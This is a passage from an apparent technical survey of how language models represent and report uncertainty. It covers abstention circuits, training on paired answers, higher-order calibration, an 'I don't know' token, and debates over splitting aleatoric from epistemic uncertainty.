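If activations contain a warning, why do models still answer? *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* investigates this in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. The researchers used questions that nobody can answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. They mixed these with answerable questions and measured each model's leaning before it wrote anything:

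margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

The 17 abstaining tokens begin replies such as "Unfortunately, I don't have enough information", and all other tokens count as answering. One Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so its top answering token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstaining token. Across all models and questions, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

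The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811. It still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on roughly 30% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4B mostly answered too readily, while Qwen 9B mostly declined too readily.

To find the components behind this decision, the researchers gave attention heads and feed-forward networks a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the gates.

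1. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from these settings, they continued with a pressure that pushed every gate towards 1. Components whose gates stayed closed got the label "abstention-promoting".
3. They went back to the same settings and pushed every gate towards 0. Components whose gates stayed open got the label "commitment-promoting".

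The components labeled as promoting either commitment or abstention made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model. The commitment-promoting ones tended to come earlier, outnumbering the abstention-promoting ones by an average of 2.5 to 1 in the first 70% of the layers.

The margin followed a similar course, rising through the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model ended up abstaining on an unanswerable question. It then fell sharply if the model abstained, but if the model answered, it kept rising until 90% of the way through and fell too late. The researchers conclude that models early on build up a push to answer, and that the later correction is often too weak.

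The results of strengthening the components support this account. The table shows the average error rates on test questions when the researchers tripled the components' outputs.

| Components strengthened | Leans towards answering an unanswerable question | Leans towards declining an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

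Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made models abstain more. The definition of the labels helps explain this. A component counts as commitment-promoting if it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, even if it does nothing on answerable questions and pushes hard towards abstention on unanswerable ones. In the paper's own example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it always pushes towards answering. The late fall in the margin is therefore better evidence for a late correction than the position of the labelled components is.

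The researchers also trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain, using each component's contribution to the margin as input. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin alone. It wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% when using only the sign. On two new datasets, it improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

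Some of the gain comes from training a classifier on activations. An existing detector that uses full states was about 79% accurate with the same training examples. The choice of components also matters, since the same kind of network trained on the same number of random components was only 69% accurate, no better than the margin. Semantic entropy did badly on this task, with an average AUC of 0.53.

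### Ignorance, unanswerability or difficulty?

These studies trained and tested their measures on different things, so together they don't show that models have a single internal signal of "not knowing". A question about a passage that lacks the answer is unanswerable for every reader. A model has to compare the question with the passage to notice this, and noticing it doesn't show whether the model can tell which birthdays it has learned. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* explicitly leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't cover the birthday problem.

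The query-level scores concern wrong answers, but a wrong answer in school mathematics usually means that the problem was too hard for the model to work out directly, though it may have known all the facts it needed. More reasoning can help with a hard problem, whereas a missing fact needs to be looked up. If a score is trained or tested on both kinds of error, a user may learn from it to be careful without learning whether the model should reason more or look something up.

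Two results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding a relevant hint raised a model's estimate of its own success on the same question, so the estimate reflected more than the topic. Ferrando and colleagues showed that changing a model's activations along a direction tied to unfamiliar names changes whether it refuses to answer. This is the best evidence here for an internal record of ignorance that affects behaviour. The evidence is stronger for names than for individual facts, and the direction may partly track how famous a name is.

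The probes that scored only about 0.6 on MAQA had a different task. They had to predict how far a model's probabilities were from the frequencies in Wikipedia, and nothing in the studies above suggests that a model represents that distance internally. MAQA's questions also all have several valid answers, so if Ahdritz and colleagues' probes succeed by detecting places with only one right word, the same approach would help little there.

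The MAQA result is also only weak evidence that the information is missing. On TriviaQA, the same kinds of probe did much worse than semantic entropy for base Gemma. A model's activations determine the probabilities of its answers, so they must contain whatever made semantic entropy work. The probes failed to extract it, perhaps because they had too few examples. The MAQA probes could have missed information in the same way, since MAQA supplied only 468 questions and a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

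A better test would use prompts known in advance to have either one right answer or many. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build one from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The prompt "Stockholm is located in" has one right answer, while the reverse, "Sweden is home to", has many. If a model's output were equally spread after both kinds of prompt, a probe that told them apart would have to rely on something other than entropy. They abandoned the attempt because their prompts were not varied enough and the models often didn't respond to them as expected.

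## What training would let a model report the two kinds separately?

Suppose a model predicts whether broken bones need a cast, and gives 50% for a large group of X-rays that it can't tell apart. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use this example to explain what ordinary training data lacks. As with the pictures of vases and faces, every X-ray may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not. If the data contains one doctor's opinion on each X-ray, half of the opinions will be "cast" in both situations, however many X-rays there are. A second, independent opinion on each X-ray settles the matter, because two doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous X-rays and never on clear ones. (Gustaf Ahdritz also worked on the study of the lake prompts, with different co-authors.)

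Johnson and colleagues cite a proof by Barber (2020) that makes the problem precise for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose each input appears only once and we assume nothing about how the data arose. Any interval that reliably contains an input's true probability must then usually contain the outcome too, written as 0 or 1. For a fair coin, the interval has to stretch nearly from 0 to 1, so it is uninformative.

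### Learning from two answers

Johnson and colleagues propose training on examples that each contain a question followed by two independent answers from the same source. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on both answers. Because a language model reads from left to right, it sees the first answer when it predicts the second. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who peeks at someone else's exam, which doesn't help a student who already knows the material.

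Take the bag from earlier, in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time. The model can't identify the coin, so it gives heads 50% on the first toss. If that toss comes up heads, then

P(heads again) = P(two heads) / P(heads) = (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

For a coin known to be fair, the same calculation gives 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50, so the first toss doesn't help predict the second. For the unidentified coin, using the first toss lowers the average loss on the second from 0.69 to 0.47 nats. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to copy to the extent that copying makes up for something it doesn't know.

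Two numbers summarize how much an answer y gains:

epistemic variance = P(y) × [ P(y again, given y) − P(y) ]

confidence = P(y) / P(y again, given y)

For the unidentified coin, these are 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 and 0.5 / 0.82 = 0.61. The table also includes the values for the two Beatles questions, given a source that always gives a right answer.

| Question and answer | Probability | Probability after seeing the same answer | Epistemic variance | Confidence |
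|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin: heads | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Unidentified coin: heads | 50% | 82% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Name one of the Beatles: John | 25% | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Which Beatle was born first? John | 25% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Once the model is in use, nobody has to supply a second answer. The software generates one answer, puts it where another person's answer would go, and reads the probability that the model then assigns to giving the same answer again. This procedure deliberately causes the error from the game with the prize and the frog, where a model treated its own guess as an expert's choice, and uses the size of the error as a measurement.

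The procedure resembles planting an answer in the prompt, a method that did poorly on questions with several valid answers. But here the model has learned from training on pairs of answers how strongly one independent answer predicts another.

### What the pairs guarantee

A model is second-order calibrated if, for each group of inputs it treats alike, it gives the correct average true probability of an answer and correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary around that average. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model has this property exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs of answers to the same input.

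If f is the true probability of an answer for one input, two independent people both give that answer with probability f². A calibrated model's probability for the matching pair is therefore the average of f² over the group, and subtracting the square of the average f leaves the variance of f. For the bag of biased coins, this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which matches the epistemic part from the law of total variance.

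When the variance is small, the model's prediction is close to the true probability for most inputs. For at least 95% of the inputs in a group, the true probability lies within √(variance / 0.05) of the prediction. This limit is 10 percentage points when the variance is 0.0005, but it exceeds 100 points and is useless when the variance is 0.16.

The confidence ratio gives a bound on false answers, meaning answers that the source would never give to that question:

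rate of false answers ≤ 1 − average confidence

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In a group of inputs, an answer must be possible for at least a fraction (average of f)² / (average of f²) of them, and this fraction is the confidence. If the model is calibrated on pairs, a system that answers only when its confidence is above 0.95 gives false answers at most 5% of the time. For example, it would name a Beatle when asked for one, but would not answer which Beatle was born first.

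The bound can be loose. It allows up to 39% false answers for "heads" on the unidentified coin, but the true rate is zero because every coin in the bag can land heads. As in the *Frozen* example, the model gets the proportions wrong without giving a wrong answer.

Whether an answer counts as false also depends on who supplies the answers used in training. If those people share a misconception, their answers agree, and the model learns to state the misconception with full confidence.

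Calibration on pairs is a strong assumption, but pairs can also be used to check it. The check subtracts the prediction from each of the two outcomes, written as 1 or 0, and multiplies the results. Because the outcomes are independent, the product averages to the squared distance between the prediction and the true probability. With a prediction of 0.5, two matching tosses give +0.25 and two different ones give −0.25. Tosses from the biased bag match 82% of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 0.82 − 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.16. Tosses of a fair coin match half the time, so the average is zero. Given a separate set of pairs, Johnson and colleagues use this to build valid intervals for yes-or-no outcomes, even from a badly calibrated model.

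### Digits of π

For their language experiment, they trained a small transformer, with 19 million parameters, on made-up text. Each example paired a request, such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with two randomly chosen true replies. A reply might name the digit, spell it, count its letters or call it odd or even. Early digits came up more often, so the model learned many of them and few of the later ones. The researchers then sampled 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits.

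The table shows some of these replies, with probabilities calculated from the published log-probabilities. The model had learned digit 236, which is an eight, but not digit 2,506.

| Digit | Reply | Probability | Probability after seeing the same reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| 2,506 | "Sure, that's six" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
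| 236 | "That is 8" | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.99 |
| 2,506 | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |

The top two replies are about equally probable, but one is a guess and the other is one of many true replies. The 0.53 is also sensible, since a guess of "even" is right about half the time.

Across all samples, the share of false replies was usually slightly below one minus the confidence, as the bound requires. Filtering by confidence worked at least as well as filtering by the reply's probability or by the number of other samples with the same meaning.

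The method failed on some of the model's own mistakes. In one sample, the model wrote that digit 236 is "spelled with 8 letters", a reply it had given a probability of about 0.01%. When it was shown this reply as another person's answer, it gave the same words a far lower probability, which produced a "confidence" of about 15,000. A garbled reply about digit 2,506, "That's spelled E two", scored 4,900. A calibrated model could never score above 1, but this model's training pairs contained no false or garbled replies, so it had not learned what should follow one.

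Keeping only the highest-scoring replies would keep the worst of these, so Johnson and colleagues rejected replies whose score was far from 1 in either direction. That works here because the outliers are so extreme, but free text from a large model can go wrong in many more ways.

They also trained an 85-million-parameter model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it in only half of the examples. When the patch was hidden, routes across the lake got low confidence, so the software rejected them and chose a route around the edge. A model that only imitated the experts would have crossed at random.

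### Tests on ambiguous photographs

At least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10H as one of ten things, such as a truck or a deer. Johnson and colleagues used this real human disagreement to test each method, comparing its estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error, measured against the spread of the human labels. They also made a harder version by scrambling the middle of each picture, which makes the model more ignorant, and randomly splitting each class into three, which makes the labels more variable.

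The second-order error in the table is the average gap between the estimated and actual squared errors across groups of similar predictions, so lower is better.

| Method | Original: estimated / actual | Second-order error | Harder: estimated / actual | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Pair training, same kind of network | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 / 0.154 | 0.022 |
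| Pair training, distance-aware network | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 / 0.150 | 0.011 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 / 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 / 0.418 | 0.387 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate didn't change. All eight networks made similar errors on the scrambled pictures, so their outputs still agreed. The best result, 0.009, comes partly from a network designed to respond to how far a picture lies from the training pictures, so the fairer comparison with the ensemble is 0.018 against 0.039.

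Pair training helps less when nearly every input has one right label. With scrambled pictures but the original ten classes, a crude method that treats all uncertainty as ignorance had an error of 0.051, slightly lower than pair training's 0.056 on the same kind of network. With the extra classes but no scrambling, the crude method's error rose to 0.540, while pair training's was 0.010.

### More than two answers

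Two answers reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. For example, the bag of 90% and 10% coins can't be distinguished by two tosses per coin from a bag in which 32% of the coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair. In both bags, two tosses of a random coin give two heads 41% of the time, and three tosses give three heads 36.5% of the time. The bags first differ at four tosses, which give four heads 32.8% of the time for the first bag and 34.3% for the second.

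The difference can matter for a prediction of "heads", because 32% of the coins in the second bag can't land heads, while every coin in the first bag can.

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if it reports this whole pattern correctly for each group of inputs. They prove that its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average for the group. With k answers per question, a model can match the pattern of k answers exactly and still miss the true pattern by up to

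(number of possible answers) / (2√k)

on a scale from 0 to 2. For two possible answers, this is 0.71 at k = 2 and 0.10 at k = 100. Two answers are enough if we measure aleatoric uncertainty by variance, as in the 0.09 for both bags. They aren't enough for entropy, which averages 0.33 nats per coin in the first bag and 0.25 in the second.

The method works on an existing model without retraining. It groups inputs by the model's prediction, collects k answers for each input in a calibration set, and turns each input's answers into percentages. The list of these percentages for a group becomes the model's report for every input in that group.

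On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k grew, with a clear gain beyond k = 2. Some of that gain arises because small samples underestimate entropy on average. Two tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to split 100–0 or 50–50, so the average entropy of the observed split is 0.35 nats, half the true 0.69. With ten tosses, the average is 0.64.

The pictures with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops of things that people recognized easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous, although one clearly showed a cat in someone's hands and people had still disagreed about its label.

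The amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of possible answers. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 1,000 inputs per group when there are two possible answers and k is 2. With ten possible answers it requires about 8,200, or 12.8 million if k is also raised to ten. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so less data may be enough. But listing frequencies this way is infeasible for open-ended text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows five billion different pairs of single tokens. A language model trained on pairs has to generalize from one question to another instead, which is where the garbled replies about π caused trouble.

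Ciosek and colleagues worked out how many pairs of yes-or-no labels it takes to check a model's second-order calibration. The error of their estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many pairs. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The error in checking ordinary calibration shrinks at the same rate, so measuring ignorance need not take vastly more examples, though each example needs two labels.

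The result holds only if the software adds a small amount of random noise to the model's predictions before using them. Without smoothing of this kind, more data might not reduce the error. The same calculation can also correct an existing model's estimates, including the disagreement within an ensemble.

### A token for "I don't know"

Pairs are expensive, so it is worth asking how far ordinary text can go. *I Don't Know* describes a cheaper design. The researchers added one token, [IDK], to the vocabulary of existing models and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top choice was wrong, they moved part of the target from the token that came next to [IDK]:

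share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of the token that came next / highest probability of any token)

For Mistral-7B, this took about a billion tokens of text and no labels. On TriviaQA, the original model answered every question and got 52% right. After training, it still got 52% right, but it declined about 28% of the questions and got only about 20% wrong, down from 48%. On PopQA, which asks about less familiar facts, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. The researchers call the losses minor, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA.

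These tests mostly have one accepted answer, so they don't show whether the token separates ignorance from ambiguity. The formula suggests it can't. Suppose a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%, which exactly matches the true distribution. Each time the training text has "Anna", training moves a quarter of the target to [IDK], although the model has nothing left to learn. It would move the same share on a question with one right answer if the model gave that answer 33% and a wrong one 67%.

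The formula also barely responds to ignorance when the model spreads probability evenly across the answers. If a model gives each of the four Beatles 25%, whichever name comes next ties for the highest probability, so the share moved is zero.

The researchers acknowledge that their objective may make little sense for some tokens and suggest applying it only to certain ones, such as names. When they tested the model on summarization, they had the software ignore [IDK] because it was likely to appear somewhere in a longer text.

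Without the factor of ½ and an extra penalty for using [IDK] when the model's top choice was right, models learned to predict [IDK] nearly everywhere. Even with these safeguards, training went wrong in the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

### Distributions over distributions

Evidential models are designed to report both kinds of uncertainty directly. For a coin, such a model outputs a distribution over the possible probabilities of heads, which is narrow if the model has little uncertainty about the coin's bias and wide if it has a lot. This format can distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown. However, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that training these models by minimising a loss on single outcomes doesn't give them an incentive to report their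 uncertainty about the bias faithfully.

One common loss takes the ordinary loss for each probability in the report and averages them. For the unidentified coin, an honest report puts half its weight on 90% and half on 10%. Whichever way the coin lands, the loss is

−0.5 × log 0.9 − 0.5 × log 0.1 = 1.20

A report that the coin is certainly fair is false, but its loss is only 0.69, so training pushes the model to claim full certainty however little data it has seen. The same happens with any loss that curves upwards as cross-entropy does.

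Developers therefore add an adjustable penalty for narrow reports. Bengs and colleagues prove that if the penalty is too weak, the model still reports certainty too early, and if it is too strong, the model remains uncertain even with unlimited data. They simulated a fair coin and measured the width of the best report on a scale from 0 (one exact probability) to 9.97 (all probabilities equally likely).

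| Strength of the penalty | Width after 10 tosses | Width after 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.9 |

After ten tosses, the reported ignorance can be almost anything, depending on how strong a penalty the developer chooses. The theorems leave open a range of strengths between "too low" and "too high", though Bengs and colleagues argue that tighter proofs could shrink it. The developer could also weaken the penalty as data accumulates, but someone outside the model would then be controlling its uncertainty.

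They trace the problem to a missing target. A coin has one true bias, so there is no true distribution of biases to compare the report with. Higher-order calibration uses the distribution of biases across all the coins the model can't tell apart as the target. This changes the meaning of "epistemic" uncertainty, which now measures a failure to distinguish inputs, whereas an evidential model is supposed to express what a learner should believe after seeing limited data. The two usually go together, but a guarantee about one doesn't extend to the other.

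### Keeping a set of predictions

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) trains several versions of one model and doesn't average them. The versions share a frozen base model but have different adapters, small sets of extra weights fine-tuned on the same data with different settings. An answer's lower probability is the lowest that any version gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no other answer beats in this way.

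Suppose one version gives Ringo 80% and John 20%, and another gives Ringo 55% and John 45%. Ringo's lower probability, 55%, is above John's upper probability, 45%, so the system answers "Ringo". If the second version instead gave Ringo 20% and John 80%, the system would return both names.

The researchers tested three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The models committed to one answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the background text that came with the questions, the models still committed to one answer 65–71% of the time, down from 87–92%.

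The rule needs no threshold, and a list of candidates is often more useful than a refusal. But it responds only to disagreement between the versions, so it has the same weakness as ensembles. If every version gives John 26% and each of the other Beatles slightly less, the system answers "John", which is right if the user asked for any Beatle but wrong if they asked which one was born first. Versions that share a base model seem especially likely to share its gaps. And when the system returns both Elsa and Anna, the user can't tell whether both are right or only one.

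### Where would the extra answers come from?

Training or calibrating on repeated answers is the only one of these designs with a proof that its estimate of ignorance is correct on average. Ahdritz and colleagues name two sources of such answers. The obvious one is to ask several people the same question independently, as the makers of CIFAR-10H did. Collecting pairs of answers for a whole pretraining corpus is impractical, but Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting them for fine-tuning, where developers already pay people to write answers.

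The other source is a larger model that answers each question many times to train a smaller one. This is inexpensive, and k can be as large as the developer likes. But the training treats the larger model's output as the truth, so the larger model's ignorance becomes aleatoric uncertainty for the smaller one. The same thing happened when researchers used a larger model to label the tokens for their probes.

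Some questions can't have a second answer. For example, nobody can rerun a patient's illness to see how else it might have gone.

Ordinary text contains repeated answers, such as the same capital or birthday on many pages, or several replies to one question in a forum thread, but they are seldom independent. Websites copy from each other, and people who reply in a thread have usually read the earlier replies. If one page always copies another, the second answer always matches the first, and the confidence for "Name one of the Beatles" falls from 1 to 0.25, the same as for a fact the model hasn't learned. If people avoid repeating a name already given, the confidence rises above 1. Repetition within one document also lowers the confidence, because an author who has named John as a favourite is likely to name him again.

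A model trained on pairs also treats underspecified questions as questions with several valid answers. Two people answering "Who won the 2023 World Cup?" may have different sports in mind. A model trained on their answers would correctly learn that its uncertainty isn't ignorance, but it wouldn't learn to ask which sport the user means.

The model doesn't need a pair of statements for every question, so this training could also help with facts that appear only once in the training text. If the model has enough pairs to learn that two sources agree on a person's birthday and often differ on a favourite Beatle, it could apply that to people it has seen only once. The guarantees carry over only if the paired questions are a fair sample of the ones users ask. People whose birthdays appear in two independent sources tend to be better known than those whose birthdays appear in one, so developers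 would have to deliberately collect some pairs for obscure people.

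## Is the line between the two kinds fixed?

A tossed coin is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, because a bystander can do no better than fifty-fifty. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Suppose a high-speed camera films the coin as it leaves the hand, and software uses the film to predict the result with 95% accuracy. The bystander's entropy then splits into two parts:

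entropy without the film = average entropy with the film + information from the film

The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats. For someone who could get the film, 0.49 nats of this is epistemic and 0.20 is aleatoric. For someone who couldn't, all of it is aleatoric, although both people give heads a 50% probability.

"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with a given model and given information, which is why Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test depends on the modeller. Because the argument over reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) compares it to the one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians.

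Adding detail can also lower one kind of uncertainty while raising the other. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two classes that overlap when a model has only one feature of each case. A second feature separates the classes, so aleatoric uncertainty falls. But the same examples are now spread over a larger space, with more gaps between them, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

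In earthquake forecasting, the division also depends on the model. According to an abstract from the Seismological Society of America, simpler earthquake models have more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty than detailed ones, but the average hazard is the same however analysts divide the uncertainty. In a review from National Academies Press, reviewers questioned how much forecast users need the division.

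### Formulas that disagree

Even when the model and the information stay the same, different formulas can give opposite answers. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describe a learner whose data leave only two hypotheses, which it finds equally plausible. For a coin, these would be that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. The table compares this learner with two others that also give heads a 50% probability. Uncertainties are in nats, and disagreement is the measure used for ensembles.

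| What the learner believes about the coin | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Every bias from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| It always lands heads or always lands tails | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement conclude that the learner with two hypotheses has the maximum amount. Others, including Wimmer and colleagues (2023), hold that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the learner rules out hypotheses. By that standard, the learner with two hypotheses has almost none, and the learner that considers every bias equally likely has the most. A third group measures how much training data lies close to the case in question, and would need more information than the table provides to give an answer.

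Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) calculate the 0.19 and the 0.69 in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* and explain that disagreement depends on how far the hypotheses lie from their average, not on how many there are. After a single toss, the learner with two hypotheses would know which one is correct, and disagreement would fall from 0.69 to zero. For the learner that considers every bias equally likely, it would fall only from 0.19 to 0.14. Both camps are partly right, because the learner with two hypotheses has more to find out about the next toss but is also much closer to certainty.

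Researchers also define aleatoric uncertainty in conflicting ways. The trigram model from earlier, which can't predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next, can't get its loss on the pronoun below 0.69 nats, however much text it trains on. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as the loss of the best model of a given type, which makes all 0.69 nats aleatoric. Others count only the uncertainty that remains given all the earlier words in the sentence. If the start of the sentence settles the pronoun, none remains, and all 0.69 nats are epistemic.

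Alamri and colleagues produced this effect with small neural networks and artificial data. Networks with only one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with plenty of data, while wider networks did not. Someone who checked only whether more data helped would have attributed the excess uncertainty to noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that widely used methods systematically lead to this mistake.

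### More data or different data

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the usual definition. We can picture the puzzle in the proof as two rooms and a hidden switch, which is equally likely to be on or off. In room A, a coin is fair whether the switch is on or off. In room B, a coin always lands heads if the switch is on and tails if it is off. A learner sees only tosses from room A and has to predict one in room B.

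The learner gives heads a probability of 50%. Anyone who knew the switch's position could predict the toss perfectly, so the disagreement between the two hypotheses is 0.69 nats, and all of the uncertainty is epistemic by this measure. One toss in room B would remove all of it, but no number of tosses in room A would reduce it, so it doesn't fit the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes.

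Young accepts that taking "reducible" to mean reducible by some data avoids the contradiction, but this makes reducibility depend on which data people can collect. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only different data would remove, and keeps aleatoric uncertainty as a third category. In practice the boundary between the first two is gradual. If one training example in a million came from room B, the learner would need around a million examples to have a good chance of seeing one from that room.

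New information can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without improving the prediction. Suppose two fair coins lie in two closed boxes, and we want to predict the left one. Looking at the right coin wouldn't help, so if the right coin is the only hidden fact in our model, the standard measure classifies all 0.69 nats of our uncertainty as aleatoric. Then someone tells us whether the two coins match. We still give the left coin a 50% chance of heads, but looking at the right coin would now tell us the answer, so all 0.69 nats become epistemic.

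These puzzles concern exact quantities, but in practice researchers have to estimate them, and the estimates for the two kinds often rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of all twelve methods they tested. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two estimates rank every case in the same order. These high correlations are strong evidence against the estimators but weaker evidence against the distinction, because approximation errors could also produce them.

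### When the next message can settle it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Who won the final?" and the conversation leaves four football World Cup finals equally likely: the men's in 2018 (France) and 2022 (Argentina), and the women's in 2019 (the United States) and 2023 (Spain). A model that has learned all four results still has to divide its probability among four teams. Asking for the year would resolve this uncertainty, but further training on football results wouldn't.

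Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose to call uncertainty epistemic whenever an available "experiment" can reduce it. An experiment is any observation, such as a user's clarification, a retrieved document or more training data. Its expected value is

gain = entropy now − average entropy after the experiment

The table applies this formula to the ambiguous question and to a clear question whose answer the model hasn't learned. In both cases, the model gives each of the four teams 25%.

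| Experiment | "Who won the final?", results learned | "Who won the men's final in 2022?", result not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which year | 1.39 | 0 |
| Ask whether it was the men's or women's final | 0.69 | 0 |
| Look up the results of World Cup finals | 0 | 1.39 |

The gains show which action to take, and also that the year is the better thing to ask about.

But the proposal makes the label depend on the product as well as the model. In a chat, the uncertainty about the final is epistemic. If the same model processes the same question overnight, with no user to ask, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a similar switch within one conversation, adapting an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. The uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, then aleatoric until it generates another.

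A clarification may also reduce entropy a lot and still be worthless. If someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, specifying which one would reduce the model's entropy from 1.09 nats to zero, but it would waste their time because any of the three would do.

### More than two sources

Other researchers want more categories. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating underspecification as a separate subject, because the traditional two kinds lose their meaning when a system can talk to its user. They also cite a 2023 work on language generation in which Baan and colleagues list eleven sources of uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) add uncertainty about the domain to the usual two.

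Ou and colleagues call the two-way split too crude for language models and divide uncertainty by where it arises: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or decoding (the procedure for choosing tokens). This helps explain why outputs vary, but variation in the output is different from ignorance. If the software always picks the most likely token, decoding adds no randomness, so a model that gives Sweden 41% and Norway 39% will name Sweden every time, even though it has learned nothing more about lakes.

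### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two terms altogether. They complain that researchers use them for at least four things: how uncertain a model is, how much more data would change that, how well the model predicts, and how spread out the data are. They start instead from a decision and the loss that each action could bring. Uncertainty is then the loss that someone expects, by their own beliefs, from the best action available:

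uncertainty = lowest expected loss over all available actions

This formula gives the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error. It gives the entropy when the action is to state a distribution and the loss is the negative log-probability of the outcome. So the decision determines which measure to use.

For a chatbot, the action might be to name one Beatle, with a loss of 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one. If the chatbot gives each name a probability of 25%, its uncertainty is 0 when the user asks for any Beatle and 0.75 when the user asks which one was born first. The new measure separates these two cases even though they have the same entropy. But calculating it requires beliefs about which answers are right, which token probabilities don't provide.

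How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, the learning method and how we gather data. If we draw a coin from the earlier bag of 90% and 10% coins and use squared error, the uncertainty about its next toss is 0.25. Unlimited tosses of that coin would remove 0.16 of this, and a single toss would remove 0.10 on average. If we could toss only the other coins in a large bag, we couldn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

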